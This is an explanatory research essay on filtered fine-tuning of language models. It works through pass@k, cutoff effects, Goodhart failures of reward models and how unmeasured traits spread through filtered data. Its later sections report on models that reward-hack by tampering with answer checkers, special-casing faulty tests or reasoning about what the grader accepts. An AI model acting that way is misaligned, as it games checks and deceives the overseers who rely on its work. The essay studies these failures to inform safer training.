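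Their explanation is that most updates go to problems that are already solved at pass@256. A problem with one success in eight samples has an estimated pass rate of 1/8, and at that rate at least one success in 256 attempts is practically certain. But the estimate can be far too high. At a true pass rate of 0.005, pass@256 is only 72%, yet one in 25 such problems will still show a success among eight samples.

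In one experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight samples had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. Filtered fine-tuning would have had an empty training set here. The result also complicates Xiong and colleagues' finding that all-wrong prompts are harmful, which they based on average reward. The same updates may hurt average accuracy but improve coverage.

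Other recent results suggest that the answer depends on the starting point and the stage of training:

- *Ring-Zero* (2026), on a model with a trillion parameters, reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised training on solutions to the same questions, it only sharpened the model.
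- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports plain sharpening in Qwen3-14B, with pass@1 up 2.1 points and pass@64 down from 66.7% to 63.3%.

An exact filtered round never lowers the pass rate of a training prompt, so it never lowers that prompt's pass@k for any k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k, but this cannot hold for all training methods. When pass@k does fall, the cause is limited samples, shared parameters or the particular algorithm.

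Part of the dispute is about the word "new". Almost any text is within a language model's support, so the claim that training never leaves the support is true but uninformative. Pass@256 sets the threshold at a pass rate of roughly 1/256. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how training could raise a model above that threshold, by improving its performance on sub-tasks it can already solve and then combining them. Suppose a problem needs four steps, each with a 10% chance of success. The whole solution then has a probability of one in 10,000, and 256 attempts find it 2.5% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 50%, a single attempt succeeds 6% of the time. By pass@256, the model has learned to solve a new problem, although it could already do every step.

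Filtered fine-tuning can also take this route if the training set contains problems that exercise the separate steps. Yang's controlled comparison is mildly encouraging. Four GRPO runs from one 1.5-billion-parameter model fell behind the original at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. However, supervised data can come from many sources, so this does not show that a model's own successes would be enough.

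### Remedies and the EM guarantee

Most remedies for missing successes change the source of the accepted responses. The EM guarantee then weakens by an amount that the earlier identity makes exact. Let q be the usual target, the old model conditioned on success, and let q′ be the distribution of accepted responses from some other source. If training raises the average log-probability of responses from q′ by Δ′ nats, then

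J_new ≥ J_old · exp( Δ′ − KL(q′ ‖ q) )

With ordinary sampling, q′ equals q, so any improvement in fit is enough for the bound to rule out a decline. When the samples come from another source, the fit must improve by at least KL(q′ ‖ q).

STaR shows the model the correct answer as a hint, which can turn a prompt with no successes into one with many. But the model may favour different solutions with a hint from those it would find without one. Suppose hinted responses to the example prompt are 30% A, 10% B and 60% the shortcut C, which is easier to write given the answer. KL(q′ ‖ q) is then 0.76 nats. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15 fits these data 0.45 nats better than the starting model, but its pass rate is 0.30, compared with the starting model's 0.40.

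**Adaptive sampling** draws more samples for prompts where successes are rare. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) adjusts RAFT's sampling budget in this way, within the EM framework. Accepted responses still come from q, so the guarantee for each prompt still holds, although pooling unequal numbers of accepted responses changes the relative weights of the prompts. The number of samples needed limits this remedy. For prompts with a pass rate of 0.01, stopping at the first success or after 256 tries takes 92 samples per prompt on average and finds a solution for 92% of them. At a pass rate of one in a million, the same cap finds a solution for almost none of them.

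**Curricula.** Starting with easier prompts also leaves each target unchanged. The guarantee covers the average over the prompts in the current round, so any benefit to harder prompts depends on generalization.

Russo suggests using one policy to gather data and another to define the target, for example by adding exploration when sampling. Gurung and colleagues did a mild form of this when they used varied prompts to collect solutions. Importance weights of π_old(y)/π_explore(y) would restore the original target and the full guarantee, but they would also undo much of the benefit, because they down-weight the responses that the explorer made more common.

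**Teacher data.** Solutions from a stronger model can lie far outside anything the student would sample. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k they tested. The comparison changes the teacher as well as the training method, so it is better evidence that good outside solutions help than that reinforcement learning is defective. The guarantee is weakest for teacher data. If q gives the teacher's text an average log-probability 0.2 nats per token lower than q′ does, the gap over 500 tokens is 100 nats, and the bound isn't useful until the student imitates the teacher closely. The 1/p limit on how much any response's probability can grow also no longer applies. Once the student solves a prompt often enough to supply its own successes, the developer can go back to sampling from the student, and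 the ordinary guarantee holds again from that point.

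## Hard cutoffs: which responses a threshold rewards

Many tasks have no natural pass or fail. A reward model may give an essay 0.83, or a program may pass 17 of 20 tests. A developer can turn such scores into a filter by choosing a cutoff c and keeping every response that scores at least c. The EM guarantee then applies only to the probability of scoring at least c, and the average score can fall while that probability rises.

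For scores between 0 and 1, the two quantities are connected:

E[S] = ∫₀¹ P(S ≥ c) dc

The average score is the probability of clearing a cutoff, averaged over all possible cutoffs. Filtering at one cutoff raises the probability of clearing that cutoff but may lower the probability of clearing others.

Suppose a model gives a safe answer to a prompt half the time and a gamble the other half. The safe answer always scores 0.7. The gamble scores 1.0 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The table shows the exact result of one round under different rules.

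| Rule | Safe | Gamble | Average score | Chance of scoring at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 15% |
| Weight by the score | 70% | 30% | 0.58 | 9% |
| Cutoff of 0.5 | 77% | 23% | 0.61 | 7% |
| Cutoff of 0.9 | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 30% |

The cutoff of 0.9 doubles the chance of scoring at least 0.9, as intended, but the average score drops from 0.50 to 0.30. This cutoff removes every safe answer and every failed gamble from the training set. A cutoff is not always worse than weighting by the score, since the cutoff of 0.5 gives the best average in the table. But the result changes abruptly at the safe answer's score, where raising the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.71 reduces the share of safe answers from 77% to zero.

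The gamble can be the better choice if someone will select among several responses and the score measures real quality. The best of four gambles scores 0.76 on average, compared with 0.70 for the best of four safe answers.

### Imitating lucky runs

Reinforcement learning researchers know this problem from return-conditioned learning, which trains a model on recorded runs to predict the next action from the current state and the run's final return (its total reward). At test time, the user asks for a high return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that the model falls short of the requested return by at most

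ε (1/α + 2) H²

where H is the number of steps, ε limits the chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the smallest share of recorded runs, from any starting state, that achieved the requested return. The proof also requires the request to shrink as the model collects rewards. Because of the 1/α term, rare returns are risky targets even when the environment is almost predictable. For a single step with ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if half the runs reached the target. If one run in a hundred did, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible reward, and guarantees nothing.

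In one of their counterexamples, with ε = 0.1, one action always earns 0.9 and another earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. A model asked for a return of 1 always picks the second action and earns 0.1 on average, but asking for 0.9 would avoid this. In another counterexample, every reward is 0 or 1. Nine tenths of the recorded runs use an action that succeeds 10% of the time, and the rest use one that succeeds 90% of the time. A model that imitates the successes then picks each action half the time, and no other target return does better. This failure is much milder, because the success rate still rises from 18% to 50%.

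Brandfonbrener and colleagues also analyse imitation of the top-scoring fraction of runs, the method closest to filtered fine-tuning. The guarantees are essentially the same, but the method learns only from the runs it keeps, and a near-optimal result may require keeping a tiny fraction. If a perfect run needs the right choice at each of 20 steps, and the old model makes the right choice half the time at each step, about one run in a million is perfect. The data contain many examples of every right choice, but a cutoff at the perfect score discards almost all of them. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps can combine good parts of different runs.

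*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling game in which one action always earns 1, while another earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When the recorded runs try all the actions equally often, a third of the runs that earned exactly 1 come from the gamble. A model that imitates those runs averages −0.17, and more data would not help. Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of imitation reliably achieves an outcome only if the outcome reveals nothing about chance events in the environment. To fix this, they group runs by behaviour and replace each run's return with its group's average. On a scale where the best possible policy scores 1, this raised performance from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

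### Where the luck comes from in text generation

Text generation has no random environment. As Russo points out, each step adds the chosen token to the text. If the grader also gives a response the same score every time, an exact round with a cutoff cannot lower the average score on a prompt, because it removes the lowest-scoring responses and keeps the rest in the same proportions.

The randomness in the gamble must therefore come from somewhere else. A model used as a grader may sample its verdict, a test may time out on a busy machine, and a search tool may return different pages for the same query. Measurements of a program's speed can also be noisy. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded programs for running fast and timed them in a hardware simulator so that timing noise could not produce false improvements.

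An imperfect fit can have the same effect as a random grader. Suppose the gamble is a difficult proof method that the model completes correctly three times in ten. The exact target contains only the correct proofs. But starting the method is much easier to learn than finishing it, so a fitted model may choose the method every time and still get only three proofs in ten right.

If the grader is random, a developer can grade each response several times and apply the cutoff to the average. With a cutoff of 0.6 and one grading, the gamble passes 30% of the time and makes up 23% of the new policy. With four gradings, it passes only 8% of the time and its share falls to 8%, which raises the new policy's average score to 0.67. Regrading does not help with a cutoff of 0.9. The gamble then passes less than 1% of the time, but the safe answer never passes, so every accepted response is still a gamble.

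### Sharper discrimination and alignment

A formula of Russo separates the benefit of a cutoff from its danger. Let Q(y) be the average score of response y, J the old model's average score, P_c(y) the probability that y clears the cutoff, and p the overall pass rate. An exact round multiplies the probability of y by P_c(y)/p, so the average score changes by Cov(Q, P_c)/p. Weighting by the score changes it by Var(Q)/J. Dividing the first by the second gives

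gain from the cutoff / gain from weighting by the score = [ CV(P_c) / CV(Q) ] × Corr(Q, P_c)

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The first factor compares how sharply the two rules discriminate between responses. The second, which Russo calls alignment, is the correlation between a response's chance of clearing the cutoff and its average score. Russo proves the result for each choice of token, and this is the version for whole responses. The comparison is with weighting by the score because that is equivalent to accepting each response with probability equal to its score, a filter whose pass rate is exactly the average score.

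In the example, weighting by the score gains 0.08. The cutoff of 0.5 discriminates 1.35 times as sharply and has a correlation of 1, so it gains 0.11. The cutoff of 0.9 discriminates 2.5 times as sharply but has a correlation of −1, so it loses 0.20.

Russo's illustration has 100 options, which the old policy picks equally often. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 and vary widely, with most of their rewards near 0 or 1. The special option has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are usually close to that. A cutoff of 0.8 works well, because the special option exceeds it 92% of the time and the others about 30%. One exact round of filtering raises the special option's share from 1% to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for weighting by the reward. At a cutoff of 0.99, the special option passes only 1.5% of the time and the others about 7%, so its share falls to 0.2%.

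### When the score itself is wrong

Regrading averages out random errors, but a reward model may overrate the same response every time. A higher cutoff then raises the average score without necessarily raising quality. Whether quality improves depends largely on how often extreme errors occur.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct. The reward model's score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus an error in each case. The table shows the percentage of accepted answers that are correct under four kinds of error, each with a scale of 1 except where noted. Laplace errors have exponential tails. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose tails shrink more slowly than any exponential.

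| Cutoff | Normal | Laplace | Heavy-tailed | Normal, scale 1.5 for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 68% | 64% | 61% | 57% |
| 3 | 92% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| 5 | 99% | 64% | 50% | 5% |

With normal errors of equal size, a higher cutoff always helps, although only about one answer in 80,000 clears a cutoff of 5. With Laplace errors, raising the cutoff above 1 brings no further improvement. With heavy-tailed errors, low cutoffs help, but high ones push the share of correct answers back towards 40%.

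*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains the difference by looking at how a response most likely reached an extreme score. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If errors are normally distributed, each further unit of error is much rarer than the last, so an extreme score most likely comes from high quality plus a moderate error. If errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is more likely than that combination.

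Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the conditions for a hard threshold. The average quality of responses above the threshold returns to the starting average as the threshold rises if:

- quality and error are independent,
- average quality is finite,
- the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and
- extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error.

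If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than every exponential, and quality is independent of the error and has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the outcome to the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure too hard is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

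Independence is the hardest of these conditions to defend. One commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post objected that a judge may be accurate on ordinary proposals and fail completely on manipulative ones, so its errors would not be independent noise. In the last column of the table, errors are normal but larger for wrong answers. At a cutoff of 3, right and wrong answers are equally likely to pass, and at 5 almost all that pass are wrong. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which reducing the error on some responses has a similar effect. If the reward model errs on mediocre responses but not on very good or very bad ones, extreme scores come only from mediocre responses, and a high threshold no longer helps.

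A lenient cutoff limits how far average quality can fall. Another comment on the post cites a theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw, which bounds the gap between score and quality when the two are correlated and the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the old one is limited. An exact round with a consistent score and pass rate p has a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, average quality can therefore fall by at most √(1/p − 1) standard deviations, which is about 1.2 at a pass rate of 0.40 and about 10 at 0.01.

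### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with very high scores found only sequences with modest scores, which a language model would almost never write. These results suggest that the errors have light tails, but they do not test whether error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the two explains why quality fell under strong optimization in earlier experiments.

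Two later studies measured how often selecting the highest-scoring of n responses picks a correct one. Neither trained a model on the selected responses, but these are the responses that RAFT would train on. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, using six reward models. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more, as in the last column of the table. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

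n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 (σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) responses. With the values from the table, n* is about 7. If the means were 2 apart instead of 1, it would be about 3,000.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that failures were rare. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on a programming task, the top eighth of responses by score had a lower share of correct answers than average. The two studies are compatible, because wrong answers may overtake correct ones only beyond 32 responses. Gui and colleagues warn that results from one pool of responses may not hold when selecting from a larger one.

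The spread of the scores alone predicted the failures poorly. Gui and colleagues checked the top-scoring responses against known answers on half the data, limited n where the check failed, and tested the limit on the other half. In the six bad combinations, limiting n raised accuracy by about nine percentage points over always picking the best of 32. Ordinary ranking accuracy, measured over all responses, predicted the failures almost as well as this check. A developer could choose a training cutoff the same way, by using human reviewers or a reliable test to check a sample of responses just above each candidate cutoff.

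### Fixed, rising and relative cutoffs

The table shows what some other selection methods do to the safe answer and the gamble, again for one exact round.

| Rule | Safe answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% of samples | 70% | 0.58 |
| Top 10% of samples | 0% | 0.30 |
| Best of 2 | 60% | 0.54 |
| Best of 4 | 51% | 0.50 |
| Best of 16 | 7% | 0.33 |
| Weight exp(S) | 57% | 0.53 |
| Weight exp(S / 0.2) | 42% | 0.47 |

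Every rule favours the gamble if it is strict enough, including exponential weights at a low temperature. Best-of-n changes more gradually than a cutoff as it becomes stricter, and its KL divergence from the original sampling distribution is smaller than that of a cutoff that keeps the same share of samples. But it still concentrates on extreme scores when n is large. Gui and colleagues note that half of the responses selected at n = 64 come from about the top 1%.

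Keeping the top K of M responses to each prompt lies between best-of-n and a sharp cutoff. Anil and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a response is kept. If a developer keeps the best two of eight, that probability is 85% for a response at the 90th percentile, 45% for one at the 75th and 6% for one at the median. As K and M grow in proportion, the curve of this probability against percentile approaches a step.

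ReST fine-tunes on one batch of samples several times, raising the cutoff each time. If every fit were exact, only the last cutoff would matter, because the responses that clear it also clear the earlier ones. The earlier passes can still help a real model by giving it more examples to learn from. Drawing new samples after each increase has a clearer advantage. To reach the top 1% directly, a developer needs 100 samples per accepted response. If the scores are consistent and the fit is exact, two rounds that each keep the top 10% reach the same target with 10 samples per accepted response in each round.

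Fixed and relative cutoffs also behave differently when filtering is repeated. If scores are consistent and each round of training fits the filtered responses exactly, a fixed cutoff changes nothing after the first round, but a rule that keeps the top 10% keeps changing the model as long as scores differ. After three such rounds, the model produces only responses from the original top 0.1%. If the scores contain errors, each round moves the model further into the range where the scores are least reliable.

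A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt if each comparison was between two answers to the same prompt. A single cutoff for all prompts may therefore accept every answer to one prompt and none to another. Best-of-n and top-K selection within each prompt avoid this, but they accept something even if every answer is bad. A shared cutoff makes more sense for a score with a fixed meaning, such as the fraction of tests passed. A developer can also combine the two approaches by taking the best answer to each prompt and discarding it if it fails a minimum standard.

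### Using the whole score

A hard cutoff ignores how far above or below it a response scores. With a cutoff of 0.70, a response that scores 0.69 counts the same as one that scores 0, and a response that scores 0.70 counts the same as a perfect one.

Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (TailRL), the method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, uses all cutoffs at once. For scores between 0 and 1, it maximizes

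∫₀¹ log P(S > c) dc

The objective is the integral of log P(S > c) over all cutoffs c, where S is a response's score. Without the logarithm, this integral would be the average score. The logarithm multiplies the gradient for each cutoff by 1/P(S > c), which gives more weight to cutoffs that the model's responses rarely exceed. With a yes-or-no reward, the objective reduces to the log pass rate, as in MaxRL. With graded rewards, its gradient is a sum over k, where each term is the gradient of the average best-of-k score divided by k.

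In practice, the method draws a group of responses to a prompt. At each cutoff, it divides one unit of credit equally among the responses that score above the cutoff. A response's weight is its total credit over all cutoffs. The table compares the weights for a group of four.

| Score | 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff of 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| TailRL | 0 | 0.230 | 0.235 | 0.535 |

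The near miss and the bare pass now count almost equally, and the perfect response counts more than twice as much as either. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average weight, so responses with below-average weights become less likely.

The largest gain was on rewriting slow C++ programs to run faster. A wrong program received a reward of 0 and a correct one received its speed-up, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, only 2.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's rewrites were both correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO, which are trained to maximize average reward, learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward stayed just below 1. TailRL's programs were wrong more often but earned 2.92 on average, and the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the input. In this case, favoring the rare good rewrites also gave a higher average reward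 than copying.

On a task that required clicking the right part of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO performed about equally with one attempt. With a 3-billion-parameter model, TailRL needed 8 attempts to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024. These experiments used policy gradients with fresh samples, so they are indirect evidence about filtered fine-tuning. But the weights are never negative before subtraction, so a developer could use them in ordinary weighted fine-tuning.

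TailRL assumes that a response always earns the same reward. If the gamble's score depends on a random grader, the policy that maximizes TailRL's objective gives the safe answer 57% of the time and the gamble 43%, because only the gamble ever scores above 0.7. That policy scores 0.53 on average, while a policy that always gives the safe answer scores 0.70.

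## Traits the filter does not measure

A model trained on responses that pass a filter learns their length, tone, method and way of reasoning along with the right answer. An exact round keeps accepted responses in the same proportions relative to each other, so the filter cannot remove a bad trait that appears in them. It can even make the trait more common if the rejected responses had it less often.

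### The covariance rule

Give each response a trait score s(y), which can be 1 or 0 for the presence or absence of a trait, or a quantity such as the number of words. Before the round, the trait's average is E[s]. After an exact round it is E[R·s] / E[R], so the change is

E[R·s] / E[R] − E[s] = Cov(R, s) / E[R]

with every average taken under the old model. For the shortcut C in the four-answer example, E[R·s] is 0.04 and E[R]·E[s] is 0.40 × 0.04, or 0.016. The covariance is 0.024, and dividing by 0.40 gives 0.06. The shortcut rises from 4% to 10%, as in the original table.

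For a yes-or-no trait, the rule simplifies to multiplying the trait's share by the pass rate of the responses that have it, divided by the overall pass rate. Responses that use the shortcut always pass, so their share grows by a factor of 2.5, the most that the 1/p limit allows. If half the responses with a trait passed, the trait's share would grow by a factor of 1.25, and if 40% passed, its share would not change.

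Filtering can change a trait even when that trait does not help a response pass. Suppose that answers of kinds A, B, C and D average 200, 300, 80 and 400 words. The old model's answers average 321 words and the new model's average 203, although the filter did not score length. The average fell because the wrong answers, which the filter removed, happened to be long.

Evolutionary biologists know this rule as the selection term of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the equation for language models. If ω(y) = π_new(y)/π_old(y), then

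change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The second term, called transmission, covers changes in the trait score of a response whose text stays the same. It is zero for traits that can be judged from the text alone, such as flattery, because their scores don't depend on which model wrote the response. It can matter for traits defined by a model's internal activations, because training may change how the model represents them. In an exact filtered round, ω is R/p, which recovers the covariance rule.

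The Price equation holds for any update, but Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them, because calculating ω requires the models from both before and after training. Filtered fine-tuning is an exception because the ω of its target is known before training starts. A developer can forecast how often a trait will appear after training by counting its share of the kept data.

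A real model can depart from that forecast, especially when one network learns from many prompts. Suppose an easy prompt has a pass rate of 0.80 and a hard one has 0.10. The model uses bullet points in 60% of its answers to the easy prompt and 10% of its answers to the hard one, regardless of whether the answers are correct. Bullet points and correctness then have zero covariance within each prompt, so an exact round changes nothing. But bullet points appear in 54% of the pooled training set, compared with 35% of the old model's answers. A network that does not fully separate the prompts may start using more bullet points on hard problems. Averaging the loss within each prompt would keep the weighted share at 35%.

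### False acceptances

A wrong answer that passes is the unmeasured trait that developers worry about most. Let f be the probability that the filter accepts a bad response, and suppose that it accepts every good one. If a fraction g of the model's responses are good, the pass rate is p = g + f(1 − g). The share of bad responses is therefore 1 − g = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and their share of the kept set is

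b = f(1 − g) / p = f(1 − p) / ( (1 − f) p )

In the four-answer example, bad responses (C and D) make up 64% of all responses. The filter accepts the shortcuts, which are 4% of all responses, so f = 0.04/0.64 = 0.0625. The formula then gives b = 0.10, as it should.

| Pass rate | Bad share of kept data, f = 1% | Bad share of kept data, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.40 | 1.5% | 7.9% |
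| 0.10 | 9.1% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 100% |

On hard prompts, a much larger share of the responses that pass the same filter are bad, because the model writes more bad responses and fewer good ones. When the pass rate is as low as f, the fraction of bad responses that the filter passes, the model may not be solving the problem at all.

Balancing the training set across prompts makes this worse. With f = 1%, 1.2% of the training responses are bad when the accepted responses to the easy and hard prompts are pooled, and 4.7% are bad when the two prompts get equal weight. If a developer keeps sampling an unsolvable prompt until a response passes, that response is certain to be bad, and there is a 92% chance that one passes within 256 samples.

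Repeated filtering helps only if the filter's errors are random. Suppose a flaky test accepts each bad response 1% of the time. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.10, bad responses make up 9.1% of the model's output after one exact round and about 0.1% after a second, because the test rejects most of the bad responses it accepted the first time. If the filter instead accepts the same bad responses every time, their share stays at 9.1% no matter how many rounds follow.

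Small amounts of contamination can matter. *Countdown-Code* describes a test environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the answer, so researchers can measure cheating exactly. The model learned to cheat from fine-tuning data that came from another model, even when only 1% of the examples were reward hacks. With f = 1%, contamination in the kept data exceeds 1% on every prompt with a pass rate below about 0.5.

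The training records do not show which accepted responses are bad. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, even if the developer logs every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient. Two runs can differ in which responses are truly correct and still produce the same log, so a monitor that uses only the log cannot tell them apart. The same argument applies to filtered fine-tuning, where every kept response has the same label. Someone has to check a sample by other means, and the checks are most useful on prompts with low pass rates. In the example with f = 1%, about nine in a hundred kept responses to the hard prompt are bad, compared with about one in a hundred from the pooled set.

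A better filter is the most direct remedy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain decisions by citing the features behind them. One incomplete check tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing extra features makes that check easier to pass, and late in training the model cited eight features where three were enough. With an exact check of the explanation, 150 steps of policy gradient raised the true score on new cases from 0.73 to an average of 0.87. Rewarding only the outcome left it at 0.71, since 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

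### Measurements of traits during reinforcement learning

Researchers have tested the covariance rule mostly on policy gradients. In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems with four answer options and said that another person had suggested one of them. They varied how often the suggestion was right and rewarded only correct answers. Each run had 100 GRPO updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses to each question. To test the model, they paired each of 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and measured whether changing the suggestion changed the answer.

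| Training hints that were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| no hints, 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 in each condition |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The Price estimate, calculated from the probability ratios between successive models, differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 at the end of training, averaged over runs. Because the Price equation is an identity, this match is mainly evidence that developers can estimate the covariance accurately from samples.

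Copying the hint becomes more common only if it passes the filter more often than the model's other answers do. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying hints that are right 25% of the time has no advantage over guessing. When hints are right at least 50% of the time, copying has an advantage until the model's arithmetic becomes more accurate than the hints. The model could learn the arithmetic, since it reached 99% accuracy when trained without hints. Runs with identical set-ups may have had different results because copying took over in some of them before the model had learned to calculate.

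Filtered fine-tuning can make a model more likely to copy wrong hints, even though the filter removes every answer copied from one. An exact filtered round would not have this effect, but a network can avoid it only if it can tell right hints from wrong ones, which requires solving the problem. Suppose a model copies the hint 10% of the time, solves the problem in 40% of its other attempts, and gets hints that are right 75% of the time. Copied answers make up 17% of the kept data, so a network that treats all hints alike would then copy 17% of the time, including when the hint is wrong.

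In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 GRPO updates on grade-school maths. They chose five features whose activation was positively correlated with reward at the start, five with a negative correlation and five with almost none. To keep the transmission term at zero, they trained only the layers above the one they measured. Positively correlated features generally became more active and negatively correlated ones less active. Both groups levelled off after about three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation predicted the direction of change but not its final size.

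A covariance measured on a checkpoint reliably predicts only the first updates of a long reinforcement learning run. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which used more than 100 million sampled responses over four weeks. The correlations can change many times in a run of that length. One round of filtered fine-tuning has a fixed target, so the forecast holds for the whole round, but a developer must measure again before the next one.

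Policy gradients and exact filtering also differ in how they treat traits that do not affect the reward. As the four-answer example showed, when two answers earn the same reward, policy gradients raise the odds of the likelier one over the other, while exact filtering preserves those odds. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* proves that policy gradients have this effect for a simple policy. In its simulations with small samples, runs that start with two equally good behaviours at equal probability end up favouring different behaviours, depending on which one the first few batches happen to contain.

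The same post describes two kinds of reasoning, one aligned and one misaligned, that do equally well in training but act differently in new situations. Under policy gradients, whichever starts out more common takes over, and the training curves look the same in either case. Exact filtering preserves the proportions, so if misaligned reasoning produces one success in ten before training, it still produces one in ten afterwards. Filtering is therefore safer than a policy gradient if the misaligned kind starts in the majority, but less safe if it starts as a small minority, which a policy gradient would have eliminated.

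If a bad strategy gets more reward than a good one, neither method is safe. In Geodesic's example, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and a hack always works. A model that rarely hacks at first can learn the honest strategy first, but enough further training leads it to the hack. Repeated filtering also favors the hack if the network uses the same mix of strategies for every task. Each round that fits the filtered data exactly multiplies the odds of hacking by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so 20 rounds raise the share of attempts that hack from 1% to 47%.

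Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about the reward itself. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes such reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

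If variety has this effect, it should push in the same direction under filtered fine-tuning. A trick that works on one kind of task has a positive covariance with acceptance only on that kind, and its share of the training examples shrinks as the developer adds other kinds. A general habit of working out what the grader will accept can have a positive covariance on every kind of task. Such a habit may spread at a different speed than it does under policy gradients, which use fresh samples and also make failures less likely.

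### Clean answers with suspect reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) found that reward hacking became more common after training, even though filtering had removed every known hack from the data. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, so the model could pass every test only by hacking, which meant writing a special case for the incorrect one. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and 28% of its solutions were hacks. The researchers then sampled ten solutions per problem, used a model as judge to select non-hacks, and removed two or three more hacks by hand, which left 146 clean examples.

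After fine-tuning on these examples with the instruction to special-case removed from the prompt, the same model hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the instruction stayed in the training prompt, hacking fell.

The EM theory needs an extension to cover this, because the responses came from one prompt and the model learned them under another. Write x′ for the sampling prompt and x for the training prompt. An exact fit then changes the average trait under x by

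( E_{x′}[s] − E_x[s] ) + Cov_{x′}(R, s) / E_{x′}[R]

The covariance rule is the second term. The first is the difference that the sampling prompt makes, which training transfers to the other prompt.

Here the relevant trait is reasoning about how to pass the tests. In the clean data, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% identified a test as wrong. For illustration, ignore the best-of-ten step and suppose that all the hacks came with a stated intention to pass. Then about 51% of responses stated the intention before filtering, and filtering lowered this by 19 points. If the model states it only 10% of the time without the special instruction, the instruction raises the rate by 41 points. The net effect is a rise of 22 points, even though filtering reduced the trait.

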